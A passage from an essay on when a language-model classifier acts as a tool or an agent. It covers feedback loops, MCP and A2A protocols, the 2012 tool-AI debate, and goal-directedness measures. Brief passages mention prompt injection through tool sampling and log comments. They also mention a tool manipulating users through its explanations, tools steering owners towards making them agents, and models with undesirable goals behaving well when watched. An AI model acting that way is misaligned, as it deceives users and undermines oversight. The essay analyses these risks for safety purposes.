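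All these guarantees cover only agreement with the strong model, which may itself be wrong. If the company sorts 10,000 messages with a 90% target, up to 1,000 labels may differ from the strong model's. If the strong model mislabels another 5%, as many as 15% of the labels could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each customer individually, and the errors may cluster in one kind of message.

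The shortcut also weakens separability. The thresholds depend on which messages were in the sample, so a borderline message might get the small model's label in one run and the strong model's in the next. The company could keep the same thresholds for every run, but BARGAIN's guarantee applies only to the dataset it chose them for.

### When the messages change

Next month's messages are a new dataset. The company can have the strong model label a new sample, or it can assume that the new messages resemble the old ones. Conformal methods, a related family of statistical techniques, make this assumption precise by requiring the old and new items to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint probability.

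*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists several ways this can fail. Someone may have picked the calibration examples by hand, the system may have changed since calibration, or an attacker may choose new inputs after seeing the old ones. New messages also differ from the old ones when a customer describes a bill complaint as a fault to get a free visit.

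*ConformalGuard* (2026) used emails from the company Enron to set a threshold at which an email classifier would wrongly flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. On 801 legitimate emails from another collection, the classifier flagged 2.1%, or about 17 emails where the target allowed eight. A classifier based on Claude flagged 0.6% in the same test. In *CARE* (2026), which checks medical summaries for omissions, thresholds moved from one dataset to another stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and missed it by half a percentage point in the other. A system can therefore keep working after its guarantee has lapsed, but the company needs new labels to find out whether it still works.

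*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which deals with small, fast classifiers, warns that when the data changes, a model's confidence scores can stop matching its accuracy, even if the accuracy stays about the same. This would matter to a company that sends only low-confidence messages to a person. The guide's figures come from a worked example, so they don't show how common the problem is.

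Suppose the company launches a new router and customers start writing that "the hub is blinking purple". The thresholds, the small classifier and the keyword rule would all need testing on a sample of new messages, because their accuracy was measured on old ones. The account-number program wouldn't need a new test, because a new router doesn't change the formula for the last digit.

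## How bounded modules combine into agents

A sample of new messages can show how accurate the sorter's labels are, but not what they trigger, which depends on the code around the sorter. With the same prompt and weights, the module can be the last automatic step before a person reads a message, or it can choose every action of a system that runs for hours. Checking that a tool does not control what happens next therefore requires examining the code around it, not just the module.

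### A fixed function in a loop

Let *s* be the state of everything outside the module that matters to the task, such as the latest message and the customer's account. The module is a fixed function *f* that turns a state into an output *a*. The surroundings, *E*, turn the old state and the output into a new state:

aₜ = f(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ).

If nothing in the new state reaches the module, its influence ends with the output. If the new state reaches it, each output affects the next input and therefore the next output. The function *f* is then a policy, a rule that selects an action in every state, like the small networks in Gross's paper. It doesn't need to store anything between calls, because the state carries the results of earlier actions forward. It can also be perfectly repeatable, and if *E* is fixed as well, the starting state determines the whole run.

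In its original use, the sorter is an end point. It reads a message and returns BILLING, then code moves the message to the billing queue and a clerk takes over.

Suppose the company automatically refunds £20 whenever the sorter labels a message BILLING. The billing system then adds a note to the customer's thread, "We have credited £20 to this account", and the code sends every new entry in a thread to the sorter. The note is about a bill, so the sorter labels it BILLING. The code pays another £20 and the billing system writes another note. The cycle repeats, and the company pays £20 each round for the same complaint.

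Every call in this loop can meet the other three requirements. The sorter receives one message at a time, gives it a defensible label and does no planning. A test on customers' messages wouldn't reveal the problem either, because no customer wrote the note.

Repeatability makes the loop worse. If the sorter labelled the note BILLING with probability *p*, independently each time, the expected number of refunds would be

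1 + p + p² + … = 1 / (1 − p),

which is two for a *p* of 0.5 and ten for a *p* of 0.9. A repeatable sorter gives the identical note the identical label every time, so the refunds stop after the first one or never stop. The fault is easy to reproduce on a test server, but in production no stray label will end it.

This system reacts to the results of its own actions but has no goal, so it is a runaway process and not yet an agent. The company could supply a goal by telling the sorter to pick the label most likely to solve the customer's problem and showing it the thread so far. The code would credit the account for BILLING, test the line for FAULT, and send the customer a question for OTHER. It would feed the result back as the next input and stop when the customer reported the problem solved. That system would be an agent because it would choose each action based on its goal and the results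 of its earlier actions, even though the module inside it would still return one of three words.

Constrained decoding limits the model's output at each step of such a system, but not the order of outputs across steps. If the model picks one of three labels in each of ten rounds, the system can take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different courses of action. A programmer can check the three branches by hand, but would need another argument to cover all the sequences.

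In such a loop, the model only has to choose what to do at each step. Ordinary code can do the rest, including deciding when to stop. Dehghantanha has the loop stop when the system reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the shared standard for connecting models to tools, is a working example of memory outside the components. Its July 2026 revision removed sessions, so each request to a server that offers tools now stands on its own, and any copy of the server can answer it. The system can still act on its history because an application can carry state from call to call, as the release announcement explains (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool returns a handle, which is a short identifier, and the model includes it in the next call. For example, a shopping tool might return "basket-17", which the model would then pass to the tool that adds an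 item.

### Tools with a model inside

A component that looks like a tool from outside can also contain a loop. An application might call a function named *research_topic* with a topic and receive a page of text. The function might run a database query, make one model call, or run an agent that searches and rewrites for an hour.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature called sampling that lets a tool use the caller's model. Normally, the application's model calls a tool, and the server runs it and returns the result. With sampling, the server can request a model completion while handling the call. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, a guide for C# programmers, lists summarising, writing text and making decisions among the uses.

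Under the specification in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the server answers the original call with an "input required" result that contains the prompt. The application should show the prompt to the user, who can edit or refuse it. The application then runs the model, shows the user the response, and repeats the original call with the response attached.

The server can also include a list of functions that the model may request. In the specification's example, the model requests the weather in Paris and in London. The server looks up both, sends the results back in a new prompt, and receives either a final text or further requests. Although the specification recommends a limit, this can repeat for as many rounds as necessary, so one tool call can contain a complete agent loop.

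Neither side fully controls a model call of this kind. The server can suggest a model, but the application chooses one. The application may also change or ignore the temperature and the system prompt, and it doesn't have to tell the server if it changes the prompt. A programmer who writes a tool this way and sets its temperature to zero can't be sure that the application will use that setting.

The July 2026 revision deprecates sampling, so existing uses can continue for now, but new software shouldn't adopt it. The feature will stay in the specification for at least twelve months, until late July 2027 at the earliest. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the proposal behind the change, cites low adoption since the feature's release in November 2024 and the difficulty of implementing it correctly. It also counts the change as a security gain, because a server's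 requests to the user's model can be used for prompt injection and data extraction.

Official sources differ on what to do instead. The specification's advice is to call a model provider directly from the server. The documentation for Python programmers, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, points to the "input required" result, which can still carry a sampling request. The older method, in which the server sends the request separately during a call, fails on connections that use the new revision.

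Tools will still contain models after sampling is removed, because a server can call a provider directly. Its operator then controls the model and its settings, and the user can't review the prompt or the response. Servers apparently often called providers directly before sampling was deprecated. Archestra's *What does MCP 'sampling' actually do?* claims that few servers ever used sampling and that most of those that needed a model called a provider with their own key. Archestra is a vendor arguing for sampling and gives no count, but the claim fits the low adoption that the protocol's maintainers report. Under the recommended design, the caller may be unable to tell whether a tool contains a model.

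### The case against wrapping agents as tools

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 on the assumption that agents need a different kind of connection from tools. One of its design principles, according to Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, is that agents should be able to work together "without limiting an agent to a 'tool.'" The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. It describes tools as having structured inputs and outputs, predictable behaviour and often no stored state, and agents as systems that reason, plan, keep state over long exchanges and behave less predictably.

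A2A organizes work between agents into tasks that can continue over time. An agent publishes a description of its skills, called an Agent Card, and other agents can send it tasks, each with its own identifier. While working on a task, the agent can report progress, deliver partial results, or pause until someone supplies missing information or permission.

The most detailed argument for the separation is a forum post, Google's *Agents are not tools*. It defines a tool as a function from a permitted set of inputs *D* to a permitted set of outputs *R*,

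f : D → R,

with an error if the input or the output falls outside its set. A call to such a tool is working, completed or failed. After a failure, the caller starts again with a new call.

The post's example is a request to change a customer's address. The system may store only email addresses and receive a postal one. It may require proof of address, or a telephone number that the account lacks. In each case, the request has neither succeeded nor failed. Some steps may be complete, and the rest depend on what the caller does next. If the customer never sends the proof, the change will remain incomplete.

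A programmer could return these outcomes as an error code or a longer reply, but then the caller has to help solve the problem, which a plain function call doesn't require. Google compares this to GOTO, an old programming instruction that jumps to another part of a program and may never return. Programmers learned to confine such jumps to a few places, and Google proposes confining open-ended exchanges to the boundary between agents. Google would still let an agent serve as a tool if the caller needs only the cases in which the agent finishes or fails.

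This is a good argument about interfaces, but it has little bearing on whether a component contains a model. The sorter always returns a label and never needs to pause, so by Google's definition it is a tool. A conventional database program may have to pause for the user to confirm the deletion of 4,000 records. In MCP, the main protocol for tools, a tool call can now pause this way by returning an "input required" result, instead of only completing or failing. In the release announcement, a manager at the database company Supabase welcomes the change because the company's tools will be able to confirm a cost or a deletion before they act.

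People who work on A2A have moved towards this view. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) write that the boundary depends on the interaction, not the code behind the endpoint. They accept that an agent may offer a simple skill as an MCP tool, which the older documentation also accepted for skills that need no stored state. Their example of a case that needs A2A is a restaurant's agent ordering an ingredient from a supplier's agent, which may suggest a substitute over several turns.

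### The opposite practice

Many programmers wrap agents as tools anyway. Microsoft's *Can You Build Agent2Agent Communication on MCP?* (2025) calls it a misconception that MCP is unsuitable for agents. For its purposes, it defines an agent as a tool that can also report progress, survive a lost connection, keep its results through a restart, and request input during a call. In the sample code, a travel agent asks the user to confirm a price of $1,200, and a research agent requests a summary from the caller's model.

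The sample demonstrates the messages more than the agents, because the travel booking is simulated and the application returns canned text in place of a model's summary. The July 2026 revision also changed two features the sample relied on, deprecating sampling and removing the sessions used for reconnecting. "Input required" results and an extension for long-running tasks now provide much of the same functionality.

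Even the A2A protocol can make one agent available to another as a tool, as the tutorial *Use an Agent as a Tool (A2A)* for Mozilla's any-agent framework shows. The calling agent then selects that agent as it would any other tool, such as a calculator.

In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) compared nine open-source protocols. They expect short-term pressure towards protocols that handle both agents and tools. In the long run, they think a stack of specialised protocols is more likely, because no single protocol can be the most versatile, the most efficient and the easiest to adopt all at once. Either way, a programmer can't tell from a protocol's name what is behind an interface.

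### What the caller can no longer assume

Cost becomes harder to predict when a tool contains a model. A currency converter does about the same work on every call, while a hidden agent may need two model calls for one question and fifty for the next. The number of calls multiplies if agents call other agents. With up to 20 calls at each of three levels, one request could lead to 20³, or 8,000, calls at the lowest level. Dehghantanha lists "Denial of Cash" among the aims of attackers, who can run up a bill by trapping a system in a loop, but this can also happen without an attacker, as in the refund example.

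The operator of the hidden agent can set limits, but the caller may not know them. Docker lets people who serve an agent through A2A limit its iterations and its consecutive tool calls. Docker's software applies these limits afresh each time a caller resumes a conversation, so they seem to limit each run rather than the whole conversation.

Replacing part of a tool with a language model also changes how the tool can fail. Suppose a telephone company's line test measures the voltage and returns OK or FAULTY, or an error if the equipment is unreachable. Someone then has a model read the measurement log and write the verdict. The interface stays the same, but the tool can now return a well-formed OK for a dead line, and the model could treat a technician's comment in the log as an instruction. The code that checks for errors was written for the old program, and its author hasn't been told about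 the new failures.

Retries become risky too. Repeating a failed calculation does no harm, but if a hidden agent pays a refund and then loses its connection before reporting back, the call appears to have failed, so the caller tries again and the refund is paid twice. Programmers prevent this in conventional payment software by giving each payment a unique number that the payment system will accept only once. An agent that chooses its own steps needs the same protection on every step that has a lasting effect, including steps hidden from the caller.

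A hidden agent can also break separability between calls. Under Docker's design, calls with the same context identifier continue a stored conversation, so the same question may get a different answer on Tuesday because of something the caller asked on Monday. A caller who thinks of the component as a function will look for the cause in Tuesday's input, when it is in the stored conversation.

When something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. If a remote agent's work leads to a wrong refund, the company may have only its request and the reply, while the prompt, the model's version and the intermediate steps are in someone else's logs. Jones and Blount regard it as an advantage that a remote agent "owns its execution" and that the client needs no access to the implementation, which is convenient while the results are good. Sampling divides responsibility differently, because the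 server's author writes the prompt, the application chooses the model and may alter the prompt, and the user approves the result.

None of this is an argument against putting a model in a tool. The operator can disclose that a model is involved, which version, how many calls it may make and whether it keeps anything between requests. A sampling response already includes the model's name and the reason it stopped. With this information for every tool, a caller can at least set a budget and decide which results need checking.

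### Connections that nobody drew

The connections in a running system can differ from those in its design. Suppose the company runs ten copies of the sorter and assumes they are isolated from one another. A programmer later adds the latest entries from a shared label log to every prompt as examples. One copy's labels can now change another's, although the design shows no connection between them.

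Dehghantanha traces attacks with a graph in which each node is a stage of the system and each arrow shows one stage influencing another. To check the fourth requirement, designers can use the same method without an attacker. They draw an arrow from each output to everything it can change, including files, accounts and people, and then look for loops that lead back to the module. Dehghantanha's graph has no loops because it follows an attack from its source to its damage.

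Even the simple sorter has some.

| What the label changes | How the effect can return to the sorter | How the company can cut or limit the path |
|---|---|---|
| The queue that receives the message | A clerk replies and the customer writes again | A clerk already reads each message and decides what to do |
| The refund | The billing system adds a note to the thread | The code skips entries that the company's own systems wrote |
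| The customer's bills | The prompt includes the last three bills | The code leaves refunds out of the prompt, or leaves out the bills |
| The log of past labels | The company trains the next sorter on the log | A person corrects the labels before training |

The path through the bills is easy to miss. The company may stop sending refund notes to the sorter and think it has removed the loop, but each refund still changes the bills in the next prompt. The path through the log takes months and doesn't change the current sorter, but an early mistake can become a rule in its successor.

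A loop doesn't by itself make the module an agent, and some loops are harmless. The important factors are whether the loop can run without a person, how many rounds it can run, and whether anyone can undo what it does. A clerk who reads each message interrupts the loop, but one who approves 300 refunds an hour without reading them hardly does. A fixed limit in code, such as one refund per complaint, works even if nobody is paying attention. Permission rules that restrict which data may influence an action can also block a connection in the loop.

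The company can check the drawing by running a copy of the system on recorded messages with test accounts. It would change one BILLING label to OTHER and compare everything that happens afterwards with an unaltered run. Any difference in a later prompt or action marks a path that the label can influence. Rounding and live data can also cause differences, so the company should first compare two unaltered runs. The experiment finds only the paths that its messages use, and it misses loops that take longer than the test.

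In the refund example, the comparison would show the extra notes within a few rounds. The company could then exclude its own notes from the sorter's input, remove the bills from the prompt, and allow only one refund per complaint. The sorter's label would again affect only which branch is selected, without any change to the sorter's weights or instructions.

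## Whether tools and agents are different kinds of thing

The same sorter can be an end point in one system and choose every action in another, so "tool" and "agent" may describe how people use a component more than what it is. The best-known argument about this began in 2012, years before capable language models existed. It was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would outdo people at almost all intellectual work. Participants often mixed claims about what a component is with claims about what people will build, though the two need different evidence.

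### A program that only displays its answer

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised the institute for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. He described both tools and agents as programs with two steps.

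| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action *A* would maximise *P*, given the data *D* | Summarise the calculation for the user |
| Agent | Calculate which action *A* would maximise *P*, given the data *D* | Carry out *A* |

Only the second step differs, so a programmer who can separate the steps can choose which program to build. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a tool "wants" anything. It might misread a question, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone. Some people objected that a tool has to collect data, which is a kind of action. He replied that a tool can treat its data as fixed and tell the user what further data would help.

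The second step is even easier to separate in a language model than in Google Maps, because the model only emits text and other code has to carry out any action. The first step is the problem, because no programmer wrote the scoring rule, so nobody can look up what *P* is, or whether there is one. Karnofsky also expected a tool to show its reasoning transparently, but a language model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer.

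Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. The program has to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the result. The explanation can be too large for anyone to follow. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences.

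A designer might therefore score plans partly on how the user responds to the explanation, and the program would then choose its words for their effect on the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a forum reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient gives up and dies as predicted, with no money spent on treatment.

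This objection applies to a language model to the extent that its training selected answers for their effect on readers. Training to predict text doesn't select answers this way, but training on human ratings does to some degree, since a convincing wrong answer can earn a good rating. The sorter can return only one of three words, which leaves little room for such effects.

Yudkowsky's doubts about getting a program to understand what the user wants have held up less well. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, one commenter recalls a thought experiment about how hard it would be to tell a machine to fill a cauldron without flooding the room, and notes that ChatGPT already interprets most requests with a good deal of common sense.

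Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to let it pursue the goal directly. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with this side effect, or could lead the owner to consult the tool constantly and always take its advice.

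Armstrong concludes that the tool would be motivated to become an agent, which is more than his argument supports, because a program can rank a plan first without doing anything to carry it out. A commenter objected that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop wouldn't create an agent that carries on. The reply was that stopping after making a suggestion doesn't limit what the tool can suggest.

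The reply is right about language models that write free text. A manager who asks one how to clear a backlog of complaints may well be advised to install a customer-service agent. The model can learn to give such advice from ordinary business writing, without any hidden motive. The manager still has to act on it. The sorter can't suggest this, because none of its labels expresses a plan.

### What people will build

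Karnofsky also predicted that AGI would be a tool by default, because nearly all the software he knew could run that way. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* points out that most software acts without a user's approval, but people notice the small part that interacts with them. For example, a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds.

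Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents. The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person's approval takes up a share *h* of the time for each decision, making everything else instantaneous makes the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose the sorter takes one second per message and a clerk takes 59 seconds to approve the result. An infinitely fast sorter would save less than 2% of the time, but removing the clerk would make the process sixty times as fast. A company with competitors therefore has a reason to remove the clerk, even if errors increase.

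The clerk may also stop catching errors. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

The other reason is that a program can learn faster if it chooses its own data. To locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, it needs on the order of 100 randomly placed examples, but only seven if it can choose each one to halve the remaining interval. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict people's moves, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by only answering questions, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

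This second argument depends on a very broad notion of action. The essay counts attention as an action because the network selects which parts of its input to use. By that standard the sorter acts many times before it writes BILLING, even though the label is its only output. The argument is also largely about training. A company can take a model that learned by trial and error, freeze it, and call it once per message. Developers have good reason to let models act during training, but a module built from such a model need not control what happens next.

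The computer scientist Boaz Barak defends a version of the tool view in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A person driving a forklift can move more than a champion weightlifter, though the forklift has no aims. Similarly, a static text predictor can supply most of the intelligence for a person or program that has aims. Barak accepts that a prompt or some extra training can turn GPT into an agent. Because many agents with competing aims could share one predictor, he thinks a world with many powerful agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent, though not necessarily safer.

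His argument relied on prediction taking up the vast majority of training compute. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training for many commercial models, so the comparison fits them less well. A frozen model still does nothing until someone calls it, but it may apply learned habits of pursuing tasks to any job it is given.

In the 2023 discussion, one commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI and Gwern with foreseeing that people would hurry to turn it into agents. That still seems fair. Companies now sell agents widely, and the models inside those agents return text when called. Karnofsky was right that capable systems could work as tools, but less right that tools would be the default.

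Even Google Maps is a less clear example of a tool than it seems. The software only displays routes, but Gwern notes that drivers follow them, which changes the traffic and, in turn, the routes it recommends.

### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

Karnofsky mentioned in passing that one could fit a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, to the behaviour of Google Maps or anything else. A system therefore isn't an agent just because it can be described as pursuing a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well a system's behaviour is predicted by describing it as an agent and by describing it as a device. The paper draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

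A device hypothesis gives the outputs directly as a function of the inputs. An agent hypothesis names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks an action that serves it. Let *x* be the inputs and *y* the observed outputs. M_d(y | x) is the probability of those outputs averaged over all the device hypotheses, with more weight on the more plausible ones, and M_g(y | x) is the same average over the agent hypotheses. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

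P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

Invented numbers can illustrate the earlier suspicion that the sorter avoids FAULT to prevent free engineer visits. Suppose the sorter answers BILLING eight times and FAULT twice on ten borderline messages. One device hypothesis is that it picks either label with a probability of 0.5, which gives this series of answers a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098. The agent hypothesis is that it tries to prevent visits and so answers BILLING with a probability of 0.9, which gives the same series a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 0.0043. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the sorter is an agent is now about 82%.

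A second device hypothesis, that the sorter merely has a habit of avoiding the word FAULT, also gives BILLING a probability of 0.9. If the two device hypotheses are weighted equally, M_d rises to 0.0026 and the probability that the sorter is an agent falls to 62%. The probability falls because the list of possible explanations has changed, even though the sorter's behavior is the same.

Unlike more messages of the same sort, the test suggested earlier can distinguish the habit from the goal. The company tells the sorter that BILLING now triggers the visit. If the sorter still answers BILLING on eight of ten new messages, the probability that it is an agent drops to about four in a million. If it answers FAULT on eight instead, the probability rises to 97%.

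A sceptic could then propose a third device, which avoids whichever label the prompt connects with a visit. It fits the switch as well as the goal does and brings the probability back down to 74%. Since someone can invent such a rule after every test, longer descriptions have to count for less. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that a long list of special cases gets less weight than a short goal. However, a program that contains a general planner and a goal is also a device, so with these weights an agent hypothesis can never win by more than a factor set by the planner's length. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider weights that penalise long computations.

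The lengths of the device and agent descriptions explain why some systems are hard to classify. A thermostat can be described as a device that heats when the room is too cold or as an agent that keeps the temperature near its setting, and the two descriptions are about equally long. AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves without searching ahead, is a fixed function like the sorter. But describing it as a device takes a huge list of weights, while describing it as an agent trying to win at Go takes a few words. A component that merely reacts can therefore be easier to predict as an agent.

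The researchers tested the method on a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and the square in front of it. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal is a particular balloon. The scores are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score is better.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
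|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| A slow route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another; agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path; agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The last two rows describe the same path. The scores favour a device by about a trillion to one if agents must keep one goal, but favour an agent by an even larger margin if agents may switch goals. An overwhelming result can therefore come from leaving out the right hypothesis. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the method had been tested only in small grids like this one. Applying it to language models would require a far longer list of hypotheses, and nobody knows what should be on it.

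### Measuring goal-directedness

A later measure also takes account of what a component can affect. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Let U be the utility function for that goal. For a single choice among *n* actions in a situation *s*, the assumed behaviour is

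π_β(a | s) = exp(β E[U | a, s]) / Σ_b exp(β E[U | b, s]),

where E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of action *a*, the sum runs over all the available actions *b*, and β sets how consistently the system favours better actions. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | s)] + ln n,

where the outer average is over what the system actually does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The name refers to the principle of assuming behaviour that is as random as possible for a given level of success.

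In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and a random guess scores −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG, because consistent avoidance is equally unlikely to be an accident.

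MEG is zero for any outcome that the system can't influence. If a clerk decides on engineer visits without seeing the label, the sorter's goal-directedness towards visits is zero, whatever happens inside the model. If the surrounding code books visits based on the label, the score can be positive. The same module can therefore have different scores depending on the code around it.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of outcome. A sorter that always gives the same label to the same message has the highest possible score with respect to its own labels, because some utility function rewards exactly those labels. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't recommend measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If the sorter's labels are steering refunds but the company measures only visits, the score will be misleadingly low.

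Easy goals are also hard to detect. In a small-grid experiment, enlarging the target area lowered the score of a policy that was still optimal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, so the company couldn't calculate it from the sorter's logs alone.

Direct tests of language models use somewhat different definitions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. For example, if a model can look up an order number when asked but guesses it during a longer refund job, this measure counts the guess as a failure to use an ability, whereas a test of task performance would count it as a lack of ability. Most of the tested models, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. However,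 the prompt supplies the goal, so the measure wouldn't reveal a goal that nobody gave the model.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour alone may not be enough to judge a system's goals, because a system with undesirable goals could behave well whenever that helps it. The paper therefore tests behaviour in altered surroundings, sometimes with several goals at once, and also probes the model's internal representations. The probes could find information that the model barely uses, as happened in the studies of rhyme.

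### A matter of degree or of description

These examples give some support to the view that agency depends on the observer. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It questions whether optimal behaviour for some task can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. The distinction is also difficult because it can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. The sorter alone may look like a device, while the sorter, the code that tests lines and credits accounts, and the customer's replies together look like an agent trying to solve a problem.

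But the observer's choice of question doesn't determine the answer. The code determines whether a label can book an engineer. If a programmer removes every path from the label to the visits, MEG towards visits is zero for every observer with a correct picture of the causes. The programmer can also remove the memory between calls or limit the number of rounds. Each of these changes reduces the sorter's influence, and the programmer can make them without deciding whether it is "really" an agent. The remaining risk is a path that nobody noticed, like the one through the customer's bills.

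The engineering view is therefore enough for a module with a narrow job and a known set of effects. It helps much less with the claim that a model has goals of its own, because that claim has to hold across situations nobody has tested. For that claim, the dependence on the list of hypotheses is a serious obstacle.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build the difference into very capable systems. LessWrong's *Tool AI* lists a post from May 2023 on his case for tool AI and for a ban on "executive AI". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. In simplified form,

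P(answer | question, data) = Σ_T P(answer | question, T) · P(T | data),

where the sum runs over the theories *T*. Suppose one theory about a silent telephone line has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90% chance of a broken cable, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20% chance. (These numbers are invented too.) The answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would answer 90%.

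The design is meant to keep prediction separate from goals. Training would reward accurate probabilities, not the answers' effects on the world. The system would also treat what people write as evidence to explain, not as behaviour to imitate. If a customer writes "the line is dead", the data would record that the customer wrote it, and the system would separately estimate whether it was true. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

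The 2025 paper presents a research plan rather than a finished system. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The main difficulty is that the safety argument applies to a predictor with the right probabilities, which a trained network can only approximate.

Several objections from the older debate still apply. Gwern warns that a capable tool will do its own search and planning, and might arrive at dangerous strategies while working on a harmless question. Gwern also notes that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Separating a statement from its truth reduces the pressure to imitate, but if a model predicts well what a fraudster would write, someone can still use the resulting letter for fraud.

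Predictions can also affect what they predict, as with the patient who gives up. A system that learns only from a fixed set of past data gets no reward for affecting events. But if its developers later retrain it on events that its answers influenced, they create a slow feedback loop like the one through the sorter's log of past labels.

The design also cannot stop its users from building an agent around it. Someone could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and ask again. The economic pressure to build agents would also remain. Using the system as a guardrail would partly relieve that pressure, since a company could keep its agents and have the predictor check them. Whether an action goes ahead would then depend on the predictor's number, much as the choice of queue depends on the sorter's label.
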